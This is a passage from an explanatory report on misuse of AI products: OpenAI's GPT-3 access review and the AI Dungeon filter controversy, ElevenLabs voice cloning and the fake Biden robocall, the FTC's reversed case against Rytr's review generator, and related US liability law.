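OpenAI foresaw spam, which appeared on the 2019 list, in the GPT-3 paper and among the grounds for ending a customer's access, but it probably underestimated the amount. The forecasts were less accurate about role-play. OpenAI had expected people to write abuse and post it on social media, and the Middlebury team had expected extremists to write propaganda. Someone who acts out a racist fantasy with a model may produce similar text purely for their own amusement, a purpose the forecasts missed. A private fantasy of this kind broke OpenAI's rules, but it may not be misuse in the sense of deliberate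 harm.

OpenAI had first designed its guidelines and detection systems around the risks it expected, such as misleading political content and malware. That should have made those risks easier to find, which makes the amount of other misuse it found more significant. But a careful state-backed group is harder to spot than someone advertising miracle pills, so OpenAI could have detected few influence operations even if there were many. It has since reported a number of them on ChatGPT.

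"Hundreds of actors" cannot be turned into a rate because the actors could be developers or the users of developers' products, and OpenAI did not give a total for either. It wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, but included none in the post.

The focus on influence operations also led OpenAI to cap the length of GPT-3's output, because people running earlier operations had written long misleading articles by hand. OpenAI then ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that the caps "had little effect on policy violations". It gave no numbers, but this finding is the closest thing to a measured result for any of its safeguards from the period. OpenAI came to believe that short posts that draw attention to misleading content might be the greater risk.

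### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which players type what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a start-up in Utah, launched it in December 2019 using GPT-2. OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. OpenAI also promoted the game in its marketing, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

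In April 2021 a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. Latitude began testing a filter on 26 April without warning players, and the filter also blocked innocent stories. One player could not mention an "8-year-old laptop". In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, another player said the game would not let their character, a mother, hug her children goodbye. Players were also furious to learn that staff might read their private stories.

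Latitude's later account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, differs from OpenAI's. Latitude wrote that it had become aware of the stories in early 2021 and had itself approached OpenAI, which then changed its content policy to prohibit them. It also admitted that the game sometimes wrote prohibited scenes unprompted, because Latitude had given the model extra training on stories that included unsafe material and OpenAI's underlying model contained such material too. As a result, Latitude banned some players for text they had not written. A count of banned accounts would include these system errors as misuse.

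AI Dungeon's stated purpose, an adventure game, gave little hint of how it would be misused, but its design and history were much better guides. The game was extremely open-ended, which OpenAI itself treated as a warning sign. Nick Walton, the co-founder of Latitude, had acknowledged complaints about sexual content within days of the launch in 2019, and players had reported from the early months that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. OpenAI nevertheless exempted Latitude from the filters that it required most customers to use.

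Even a stricter review would have had trouble with a product like AI Dungeon. Reviewers can judge whether a customer has a plausible product and has thought about abuse, and can test a few inputs, but they cannot see what thousands of strangers will type into it later. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day in March 2021, when over 300 applications used it. If all those words came from the applications, each produced an average of about 15 million a day. AI Dungeon alone had more than 20,000 daily players.

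A security flaw gave outsiders a rare look at what those players were doing. The player who discovered it downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April 2021, analysed 188,000 of them, and found that 31% contained words suggesting explicit sex. Latitude's rules allowed most kinds of adult content, and OpenAI did not announce its ban on such content until that November, so much of this was not misuse.

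Some players left for NovelAI, a new rival built on an open-weight model. A reporter for Utah Business watched its chat server grow from nothing to over 6,000 members within days. Many players objected to the false alarms and the loss of privacy, so these numbers do not show how many wanted the prohibited scenes. But anyone who did want them could now turn to a service that OpenAI could not monitor.

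### Did the review reduce misuse?

OpenAI appears never to have published how many products it refused, or whether approved products broke the rules less often than others. In its March 2022 post, it said it believed its approach had reduced harm compared with "a more hands-off approach", but it gave no figures for either.

The closest thing to a published approval rate is a spokesperson's statement to TechCrunch in March 2023 that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process". A high approval rate could mean that the review made little difference, that it deterred dishonest developers from applying, or that it led honest ones to add filters and limits before they applied. It also doesn't measure how people used the products after approval, which was the problem with AI Dungeon.

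It is hard to learn much from the removal of these hurdles either, because too much else changed. In the year before the waiting list ended, OpenAI introduced a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. On the day it ended the list, it also published new content rules with a longer list of prohibitions, covering nine categories that included political and adult content. A before-and-after count of violations would mix the effects of these changes with those of any influx of users.

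The end of registration in November 2022 has the same problem. OpenAI replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. A developer forum thread, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, quotes the company's prediction that this would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". Three weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which let people use a similar model without building a product. If misuse through the API fell after that, some of it may have moved to ChatGPT.

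OpenAI could have run a better test with its own records by comparing products launched shortly before 25 October 2022, when developers still had to wait for approval, with products launched shortly afterwards. If it monitored both groups in the same way over the same later period, a difference in violations per end user would be some evidence of the wait's effect. The second group would be small, though, because OpenAI dropped registration as well only 15 days later.

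OpenAI said it ended the waiting list after gaining confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. This suggests that it considered monitoring a good enough substitute for the wait, but it also had a commercial reason to end the list, since a company that sells access earns more when customers can start immediately.

### Access through the API today

OpenAI now reviews a customer's purpose only in particular cases. Under the usage policies in force since 20 November 2026, a company does not need prior approval just to build OpenAI's models into an app, but a platform that gives other people direct access to the models does, as does anyone who uses them for national security, law enforcement or intelligence. OpenAI may also allow a specific partner to do something the policies prohibit, after considering who the partner is, what it proposes and which safeguards it has. OpenAI's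 *Changelog* lists separate approval for some specialised models, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, which authorised security testers use to reproduce vulnerabilities and check whether attacks work. OpenAI verifies the customer's identity for some other advanced models.

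## ElevenLabs and voice cloning

ElevenLabs, a start-up that sells synthetic speech, tightened its controls over time, whereas OpenAI started with strict controls on GPT-3 and then loosened them. In January 2023 ElevenLabs let people sign up quickly and start cloning voices, and it added hurdles after some of them had misused the software. The function of a voice-cloning product should give a good idea of its misuse, since impersonation made up 55% of the audio counts that Marchal and colleagues recorded.

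### The advertised uses

ElevenLabs announced its beta version on 23 January 2023. According to Futurism, the company promised in a press release to "revolutionize audio storytelling" and aimed its website at "creators and publishers". Vice reports that the company named newsletters, books and videos as things the software could voice. It also offered voice cloning. To clone a voice, a customer had to upload a clean recording of the speaker lasting more than a minute.

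ElevenLabs now lists more uses. Its *ElevenCreative* page offers voiceovers, advertisements, lifelike avatars and translation into more than 90 languages, and invites customers to "clone, change or design voices". Its *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) also describes reading information aloud to people with poor sight or low literacy, 24-hour enquiry services for governments, and a voice assistant for Brazil's electoral court.

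Most of these uses, such as newsletters and enquiry lines, work well with an invented voice. Cloning a real person's voice matters when listeners are supposed to recognise the speaker, for example when an author wants to narrate a book without spending a week in a studio, or when an actor dubbed into Portuguese should still sound like themselves. A fraudster who phones a grandmother also needs a voice she knows to say words its owner never said.

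### How a short recording becomes a voice

ElevenLabs' own system may differ in its details, but a common design works like this:

1. The developer trains a model on many hours of speech from many people, together with transcripts. The model learns how written words correspond to sounds, and how one speaker's sounds differ from another's.
2. The customer uploads a sample of the voice to be copied. Part of the system, called a speaker encoder, turns the sample into a list of numbers that captures features such as pitch, accent and tone.
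3. The customer types some text. The model works out how that text would sound from a speaker with those numbers.
4. A final component converts the result into an audio file.

The sample can be short because the model has already learned how people speak in general and only has to pick up what is distinctive about one person. Longer recordings usually give a better likeness, and some products use them to train the model further on that voice. A journalist at GZERO Media paid $22 for ElevenLabs' mid-tier plan, which included this "professional" cloning, and uploaded more than ten minutes of audio. Speechify, a rival that began as a reading aid for people with dyslexia, uses a sample of 5 to 60 seconds.

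The software processes a voice in the same way whether a narrator agreed to supply a studio recording or a stranger took a clip from a wedding video without the speaker's consent. A developer that wants to prevent unauthorised copies therefore has to add a separate check for consent, and most of the changes ElevenLabs has considered since 2023 are attempts to do this.

### The first week

By Sunday 29 January 2023, six days after the launch, users of the anonymous message board 4chan were sharing clips of cloned celebrity voices. Vice described one clip in which a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*, and another in which a voice like the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about a congresswoman. Other clips were harmless. One post with a wide selection of the clips included a link to the ElevenLabs beta, which suggests but does not prove that the software produced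 them.

The next day ElevenLabs wrote on Twitter, without giving numbers, that people were "overwhelmingly" putting its technology to good use but that it was seeing "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases".

Anyone who read the launch advertising could have guessed that people would imitate others without permission, but it would have been harder to guess that the first wave of misuse would be fake recordings of celebrities saying vile things, made to amuse strangers. Fraudsters and 4chan users need the same feature, so the advertised function gives no reason to expect one group to misuse it before the other.

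ElevenLabs asked the public for suggestions and listed three ideas of its own, which International Business Times quoted: requiring payment details or full identity verification, having customers prove their right to a voice by submitting a voice sample of a set text, or withdrawing the cloning tool and checking every request by hand. On 1 February, the company announced that it would stop free users from creating custom voices, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). The company also promised a tool to detect AI-generated audio and said it would ban accounts reported for harmful content.

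Payment makes misuse more expensive and usually leaves a record of who paid. But shortly before December 2026, ElevenLabs was advertising a first month's subscription for only $1. Payment should deter casual misuse more than fraud, because a teenager who wants to post one offensive joke may not bother to find a bank card, while a subscription will hardly put off a fraudster who hopes to steal thousands of dollars. ElevenLabs had given no count of misuse before the change, so outsiders have no baseline to check this against.

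### The New Hampshire robocall

A year later, someone used ElevenLabs to imitate President Joe Biden. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like his voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election".

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, traced the call to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Its order fining him, *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024), reconstructs the preparations from emails, payment records and an interview. At 8:57 am on 20 January, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew about AI. The acquaintance made the recording with ElevenLabs' software and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid $150 for the work.

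The next evening a company called Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls on Kramer's instructions. Recipients saw the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was leading a campaign for Biden. Kramer had found the number in public election filings and chosen it deliberately.

This happened almost a year after ElevenLabs restricted cloning to paying customers, so the restriction did not stop everyone. How many people it deterred cannot be judged from one case. Kramer himself never needed an account. An identity check at ElevenLabs might have led investigators to the acquaintance, a magician from New Orleans, but they would still have had to find out from the magician or someone else that Kramer had ordered the recording.

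The FCC concluded that Kramer had intended to defraud and cause harm, but according to Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Kramer testified that the call was meant as a wake-up call about the dangers of AI. Investigators had the emails, the payments and a long interview, and Kramer still contests their conclusion. A software company is therefore unlikely to infer a customer's aim from a few lines of text.

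### Who paid for it

In September 2024, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for using a false telephone number. US law forbids callers to transmit misleading caller identification with intent to defraud or cause harm, and the FCC noted that a violation does not depend on the content of the call. This law would not have applied if Kramer had used the same cloned voice without falsifying the number. On 8 February 2024, after the calls, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on "artificial" voices in robocalls cover AI-generated voices.

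In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. According to Ramer, the defence argued that the national party had not sanctioned the primary, that Biden was not a declared candidate in it, and that the recording did not include his name.

Kramer lost a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters, however, largely because Kramer did not take part. On 21 November 2025 a federal court ordered Kramer to pay $22,500 to three voters. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer refused to pay either this sum or the FCC's fine. Free Speech For People, a legal advocacy group, says the court also permanently barred Kramer from similar schemes, and that the three companies sued alongside Kramer settled.

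The FCC also penalized Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put thousands of the calls onto the telephone network. Neither penalty concerned the sale of voice-cloning software, so other vendors had little reason to see either one as a warning about their own checks.

### What the carrier had to learn about its customers

Lingo's mistake was similar to relying on a ticked box. American carriers attach a rating to each call to tell other carriers how far they can trust the caller's number. To give the top rating, A, a carrier must be able to identify its customer and have verified that the customer is entitled to use the number. A B rating means the carrier knows the customer but has not verified their right to the number, and a C means it has no relationship with whoever started the call.

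Lingo gave an A rating to 3,978 of the New Hampshire calls. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), Lingo relied on a certificate from its customer, Life Corporation, whose equipment Voice Broadcasting was using. Life had promised to identify its customers and make sure they were entitled to their numbers. Lingo also relied on earlier research into Life and 16 years of Life's calling patterns, but did not check the number independently.

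In May 2024 the FCC proposed a $2 million penalty, citing a failure to use reasonable know-your-customer procedures. One FCC commissioner objected that the regulator had never required more than Lingo had done, although the certificate was a one-page form with no investigation behind it. Lingo settled that August for $1 million and agreed to new procedures:

- It may give an A rating only if it issued the telephone number to the caller itself.
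- Before it sells a business the type of internet telephone line that Life used, it must obtain the company's legal name, place of formation, tax number where there is one, address and telephone number. Government records, leases, utility statements or similar documents must confirm most of these.
- It must verify what the business does, for example from its website or shop, and confirm that the person placing the order has authority to do so.
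- It must confirm that no court or regulator has found that the customer broke the law on robocalls.
- It may not accept cryptocurrency, gift cards or cash as payment for calls.

Individuals have to supply fewer details. When Lingo passes on calls from another carrier, it must also confirm that the carrier has responded promptly to requests to trace suspicious calls.

Most of these checks would probably not have stopped the fake Biden call. Life was a real company that Lingo had known for 16 years, and the person behind the call was a customer of Life's sister company. The rule on A ratings is more relevant, because Lingo had not issued the number that Kramer borrowed. Under that rule, Lingo could not have vouched for the calls so strongly, and other carriers would have had more reason to distrust them, though the calls might still have reached voters.

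The FCC's head of enforcement argued that know-your-customer procedures "will deter bad actors". The settlement was not designed to test that claim, since it requires Lingo to report on whether it has followed the procedures but not to count the spoofed calls that still get through. The reports are due after 90 days and then every year, for three years.

### Six products and their consent checks

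In March 2025 the non-profit Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, an assessment of six voice-cloning products. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from an existing recording to see what each company would do to prevent it. They concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

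Those four were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. IT Brew (2025) reported that they relied on self-attestation, meaning the researchers only had to tick a box or otherwise declare that they had the right to copy the voice. Descript asked for a recording of a consent statement, and Resemble AI also had a step to confirm consent. The researchers found that both steps could be defeated.

The companies also differed in what they asked about the customer. Claburn, writing for The Register, reported that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account. Together the two findings give the following picture:

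| Product | Check on the speaker's consent | Details needed to open an account |
|---|---|---|
| Descript | Recorded statement | Name and email address |
| ElevenLabs | Self-attestation | More than name and email address |
| Lovo | Self-attestation | Name and email address |
| PlayHT | Self-attestation | Name and email address |
| Resemble AI | Step to confirm consent | More than name and email address |
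| Speechify | Self-attestation | Name and email address |

Descript made some effort to check that the speaker had consented but hardly any to identify the customer, while ElevenLabs did the opposite. A consent check can prevent an unauthorised clone, whereas customer details mostly help to find the person responsible afterwards.

The assessment tested safeguards but did not count how many customers of any product had cloned a voice without permission. A product with a weak check may have little misuse because few people use it. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, Consumer Reports acknowledged that the sample was small, that some of the information came from the companies themselves, and that not all of them replied.

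A later test suggests that at least one of the companies changed little. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, asked state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against Speechify. Its *Draft Complaint* (2026) reports that testers could still open an account with only an email address and that Speechify still relied on a ticked box for consent. Speechify also asked them to read a set script, but they were able to clone Biden's voice from a speech and have it deliver the New Hampshire message.

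The complaint calls for enforcement, so the people who wrote it had reason to look for failures, but the Biden recording is strong evidence that the product allowed this misuse. One company's safeguards can also achieve little alone. Even if ElevenLabs now blocks Biden's voice completely, someone who wanted to do what Kramer did could use Speechify, where plans with cloning start at $19 a month.

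The testers also used Speechify's ready-made voices to recreate several ordinary scams, including calls about an unpaid delivery fee and an unresolved tax bill. Fraudsters who pose as a delivery company or a tax office do not need to sound like a particular person, so even a perfect consent check on cloning would not stop these scams. The scams use the same feature that Speechify sells for reading documents aloud.

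### ElevenLabs' safeguards in 2026

ElevenLabs has added checks since the assessment, or at least now describes more of them. Its elections page, last updated in October 2026, lists measures that act at different stages.

Before it creates a clone, ElevenLabs screens the uploaded sample against a list of "No Go Voices", which covers public officials, candidates, celebrities and other well-known people. It also uses a check it calls Voice CAPTCHA. The customer reads a newly generated script aloud, and the software compares that live recording with the sample. If the voices differ, the customer is presumably trying to clone someone else. Voice CAPTCHA resembles the set-text idea that the company suggested in January 2023.

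A blocklist could have prevented most of the misuse that made ElevenLabs notorious, including the Emma Watson clip and the fake Biden recording, because the victims were famous. It would not stop a fraudster from cloning a student's voice to deceive the student's parents. Private individuals depend on the live comparison, and ElevenLabs does not say on the page when it introduced this check or whether every kind of clone requires it.

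Automated systems also scan what customers generate for scams, hate speech and child abuse, and can block some of it before the software produces any audio. Misuse is difficult to detect when the words are innocent. Kramer's script contained no threat, slur or request for money, and could easily have passed through a filter as a normal campaign message. A tearful request for bail money might come from a fraudster or a radio playwright.

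The remaining measures work after the audio exists. ElevenLabs can trace a clip to the account that made it, and since 2023 it has offered a free tool that anyone can use to check whether a clip came from its software. In June 2026 it also adopted SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*). The watermark is a pattern in the audio that listeners do not notice but a detector can find. It could help a newspaper check a leaked recording of a candidate, but it is much less useful to someone who answers the phone and hears what sounds like their daughter crying, unless the phone company or the handset checks the call as it happens.

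ElevenLabs gives no enforcement figures on the page, such as how many uploads the blocklist stopped, how many customers failed the live comparison or how many accounts it closed. These figures would not give a rate of misuse. The number of failed comparisons would at least show how often people try to clone a voice that does not match their own, although some failures would come from honest customers with a cold or a bad microphone.

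### Products for approved customers only

Other companies decided not to offer cloning to the general public. Microsoft opened its custom neural voice service in 2021 only to customers whose applications it had approved, and required a recording of the speaker giving consent. In March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from a 15-second sample. It gave access to a small group of partners, who had to obtain the speaker's consent and agree not to impersonate anyone without it.

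These products have few customers, so they would have few recorded incidents even if screening had no effect on how those customers behave. Comparing their public records with that of ElevenLabs therefore doesn't show that screening works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 users misuses either kind of product and that outsiders identify the software in one of every 50 cases. Each product would then average one recorded incident per 500,000 users.

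| Invented figures | Open product | Product for approved customers |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Expected misusers | 100 | 0.05 |
| Expected cases traced to the product | 2 | 0.001 |

The open product would have about two public scandals and the restricted one almost certainly none, even though their users are equally likely to misuse them. If the restricted product's users were 100 times as likely to misuse it, it would probably still have no scandals, because the expected number of traced cases would be only 0.1.

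The customers probably also differ in ways unrelated to the screening. A broadcaster that wants to recreate its presenter's voice has lawyers and a reputation to protect, and would probably behave well without filling in a form. Some would-be fraudsters never apply, and others can use a product that only asks them to tick a box, or run open-source cloning software on their own computers. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, acknowledged to Claburn that open-source software complicates matters, but still thought it was worth pressing American companies to do better.

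Restricting access to a product reduces the number of people who can misuse it, which may be all its developer wants. Whether it reduces fraud overall depends on how many fraudsters switch to other tools. Researchers would also have to weigh any reduction in fraud against the harm to honest customers who couldn't get access, such as a patient who is losing the ability to speak and has no institution to apply on their behalf.

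### How much voice fraud there is

Official US figures give some idea of the scale of AI-related fraud, but they include very little about cloned voices. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center included a section on AI for the first time in its report for 2025. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 22,364 AI-related complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, about 4% of all the losses reported to the centre. Older people lost $352 million of this, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

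Investment scams accounted for most of the AI-related losses, at $632 million according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Fraudsters often promote these scams with fake profiles or videos of public figures, and some of the videos presumably use cloned voices. SecureWorld, a cybersecurity news site, puts losses from "distress scams", in which a caller imitates a family member in trouble, at just over $5 million, which is about 0.6% of the AI-related total.

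Distress scams receive far more attention than that share would suggest. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, October 2026) reports one such case, along with a voice researcher's advice that every family agree on a safe word. Such calls are terrifying even when nobody pays, and dollar losses do not capture that. Still, someone who knew voice cloning only from the news would probably expect losses much higher than $5 million.

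The true figure may well be higher, since the FBI warns that its AI totals could be too low, and they depend on a victim or an investigator recognising that AI was used. The totals may also include cases that didn't involve AI. For example, a frightened parent may mistake a crying stranger on a bad line for their child and later attribute the voice to AI. There is no earlier total for comparison because 2025 is the first year with a separate AI section.

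The Consumer Federation of America's complaint cites FTC data showing that Americans lost $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025. That total includes losses to people who posed as tax officials or bank staff in their own voices, so it doesn't measure the damage done by voice-cloning products.

None of these totals shows which software was used. In the state tables of the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, "AI Related" is a label that staff can add to another type of crime for tracking purposes, and it covers both cloned voices and computer-written love letters. The New Hampshire case was unusual because the FCC could name the product. The agency relied on an analysis of the recording by Pindrop, an audio-security company, and on a press report of what the magician had said about making it. A family that loses $5,000 after a two-minute call usually has neither a recording nor an account from the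 person who made the fake voice.

ElevenLabs' watermark could help fill part of this gap. Banks or police forces could collect recordings of scam calls and run them through the detector to estimate what share of the detectable clips came from ElevenLabs, and whether that share fell after the company tightened a check. They would need to know how well the watermark survives a telephone line, and to track the total number of scam calls in case scammers had switched to other tools.

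## Rytr and the law on a tool's stated purpose

After the fake Biden call, the FCC penalised the consultant who ordered it and a carrier that put it on the telephone network, but not the company whose software made the voice. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, did act against a toolmaker, Rytr, over a feature of its AI writing assistant that wrote reviews. Rytr settled, but in December 2025 the FTC cancelled the settlement. Its commissioners had the same facts both times but disagreed about how much a tool's design shows about how customers use it.

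### The feature and its heaviest users

Rytr called its product a "writing assistant" and listed 43 "use cases", such as emails, blogs and story plots. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Rytr had offered a use case called "Testimonial & Review" since April 2021. The customer chose a language, a tone such as "convincing" or "critical" and a level of creativity, then typed in a name, a title or some keywords. The software wrote up to three versions, which the customer could copy and post elsewhere. For $29 a month, customers could generate unlimited text for all 43 use cases.

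The software made up details the customer hadn't supplied, with no information about whether they were true. Given only "this product" and "dog shampoo", it generated a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet now shed less and had a shinier coat. Asked about a roof inspection, it generated a review that included the line "I am a roofer by trade" and described the writer as a customer of over two years.

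Rytr's records showed that 630 subscribers had generated over 100 reviews each, 114 over 1,000 and 24 over 10,000. One subscriber generated more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of about one every 70 seconds. That is too fast for the reviews to have described the subscriber's own purchases.

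If each group includes the smaller ones, the 630 subscribers generated at least this many reviews between them:

83,000 + 39,200 + (22 × 10,000) + (90 × 1,000) + (516 × 100) = 483,800

The FTC did not say how many subscribers Rytr had, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. Rytr earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023. Assuming all of that came from subscriptions, Rytr had about 10,900 subscribers at a time if everyone paid the highest monthly price, and more if some paid less. The 630 heavy users were therefore at most about 6% of subscribers.

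A small share of customers can still produce most of the reviews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another 30,000 subscribers wrote two honest reviews each. About 98% of the feature's users would be honest, but at least 89% of the reviews would come from the heavy users. Whether most use of the feature was honest would then depend on counting customers or reviews.

### What the FTC alleged and what it inferred

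Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive shoppers. It also called the feature unfair. Under the Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

The FTC had Rytr's records of how many reviews subscribers generated, and samples of the text. It did not identify any review that anyone had posted, any shopper who had believed one, or any honest business that had lost a sale. It inferred the harm from the feature's design. It argued that reviews full of invented details "would almost certainly be false" for the people who posted them, so the feature had no legitimate use or almost none ("no or de minimis").

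This inference is strong for the subscriber with 83,000 reviews of moving services, because it is hard to think of an honest reason to generate them. It is weaker for the handbag reviews, because the FTC's sample contains no claim that the writer bought the bag, and a shop could have used the text as a product description. The usage figures offer no real support for the inference about the great majority of subscribers, who generated 100 reviews or fewer.

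The majority's case did not depend on what Rytr called the feature. Replying to public comments, the FTC (2024) wrote that the tool "by design" let people generate thousands of genuine-sounding reviews with almost no input, but denied that every company offering a review generator would be breaking the law. Consumer Reports (2024) supported the case, arguing that misleading reviews were the tool's likely use and that the injury to consumers was foreseeable. SIIA, a software trade association, sided with the dissenters in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), quoting their objection that the harms were speculative.

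Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 imposed no fine, but it barred Rytr for 20 years from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews or testimonials.

That wording made the ban depend largely on a tool's stated purpose. Rytr could apparently have kept a general writing tool that produced a review on request, as long as it did not advertise the tool for reviews. The Consumer Federation of America and two other groups asked the FTC to make Rytr restrict prompts clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk. The FTC declined, saying the ban was already broad enough.

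Nobody appears to have measured whether the order reduced the number of fake reviews. Rytr had already withdrawn the feature by September 2024, so a before-and-after comparison would need to start earlier. It would also need to follow the heavy users to other products, since any general-purpose chatbot can write positive reviews.

### The dissents

Two of the five commissioners voted against the case. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traced the "means and instrumentalities" theory to a 1922 ruling against a company that sold clothing falsely labelled as wool. The shops knew the labels were false, but their customers did not. Ferguson argued that regulators had since used the theory against two kinds of supplier. The first sold products that were deceptive in themselves or useful only for breaking the law, such as punch boards made for illegal lotteries. The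 second supplied misleading sales material for others to pass on, as the organisers of pyramid schemes do.

Ferguson thought Rytr fitted neither description, because a customer could use the feature to draft an honest review. If a tool's maker were liable just because the tool could be misused, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be liable too.

The comparison with pencils is not very good, because a pencil does not invent the details in a review. But a general chatbot does if someone asks it for a dog-shampoo review, so Ferguson had reason to worry about how far the FTC's theory might reach.

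Ferguson accepted that a toolmaker can be responsible for deception. He said he "might agree" with bringing the case if Rytr's feature had no legitimate use. He also accepted that a company could be liable for a tool with lawful uses if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to deceive. The disagreement was therefore partly about how many customers used the feature honestly and what Rytr knew about the rest. The FTC had evidence from Rytr's records of extraordinary volumes of text, but it did not allege that Rytr knew what customers did with it.

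Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected that the majority treated drafts as finished reviews. She argued that offering three versions to compare suggested Rytr did not mean people to post them unread. She also argued that an invented detail could be useful. A dog owner who reads in a draft that a shampoo reduced shedding might remember that their own dog has been shedding more, correct the draft and post a more informative review. Holyoak also pointed out that the FTC had not said how long most of the heavy users took to generate their reviews, so 100 reviews might have been spread over years.

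Holyoak acknowledged in a footnote, however, that some of the high-volume drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used". Whether or not the moving-company reviews were honest, the dissenters objected that the FTC had not shown that anyone posted them, and that it had banned the feature for honest customers too.

### Why the FTC reversed itself

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, voted to set the Rytr order aside, with Rytr's consent.

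The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopts the dissents. The FTC found that Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material, that its product was not inherently deceptive, and that the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known of any unlawful use. It also found that the complaint had not shown a likely injury or properly weighed the tool's benefits. It concluded that because the original order corrected no violation, it protected nobody and burdened a young industry.

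The FTC cited no new evidence about Rytr's customers, so the reversal doesn't show that they used the feature honestly. The FTC also said that the old complaint acknowledged a legitimate use, writing an editable first draft. But the paragraph it cited mentions only producing "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews" quickly and with little effort, which a fraudster would value too.

The FTC said it would continue to act against people who use AI to break the law. As an example, it cited its case against DoNotPay, which it had accused of deceiving consumers about what its AI service could do.

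### Video recorders, file sharing and internet access

Ferguson's dissent relied partly on copyright law, where the Supreme Court has ruled several times on products with both lawful and unlawful uses. *Sony v. Universal* (1984) concerned the Betamax video recorder. Some people could use it to copy films for sale, but others recorded television programmes to watch later, which the Court considered lawful. It held that Sony was not liable for its customers' infringement because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Under this test, a court considers what the product can do and does not have to work out what share of owners break the law.

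*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned software that let people swap files directly with one another. Users could swap any kind of file, but they mostly shared copyrighted music and videos. The Court decided the case on Grokster's conduct, not on the amount of infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that Grokster differed from Sony because it took "active steps" to encourage infringement, including marketing its software to users of Napster, a similar program.

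The marketing mattered because the software handled home videos and pirated films in the same way, so its function alone could not show which use the distributor intended. But Napster's users were known mainly for sharing copyrighted files, so an advertisement offering them a replacement suggests that the distributor wanted infringement rather than only expecting some. The advertisement is evidence of that intent even if it never mentions breaking the law.

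The complaint against Rytr quotes no comparable advertisement. "Testimonial & Review" names a lawful kind of writing. The word "testimonial" may hint at business customers, since companies usually collect testimonials to promote themselves, but that is very different from marketing to people known for posting fakes.

The Court narrowed copyright liability further on 25 March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers they had repeatedly reported for illegal downloads, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. The justices reversed the lower court's judgment 9–0 (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing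 that some customers would infringe did not make Cox liable, because it had not promoted infringement and internet access has many lawful uses.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority had limited the law unnecessarily. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, the law professors Cotropia and Gibson (2026) write that the majority opinion "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'". The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue technology companies, including AI developers, when customers use their tools to infringe copyright.

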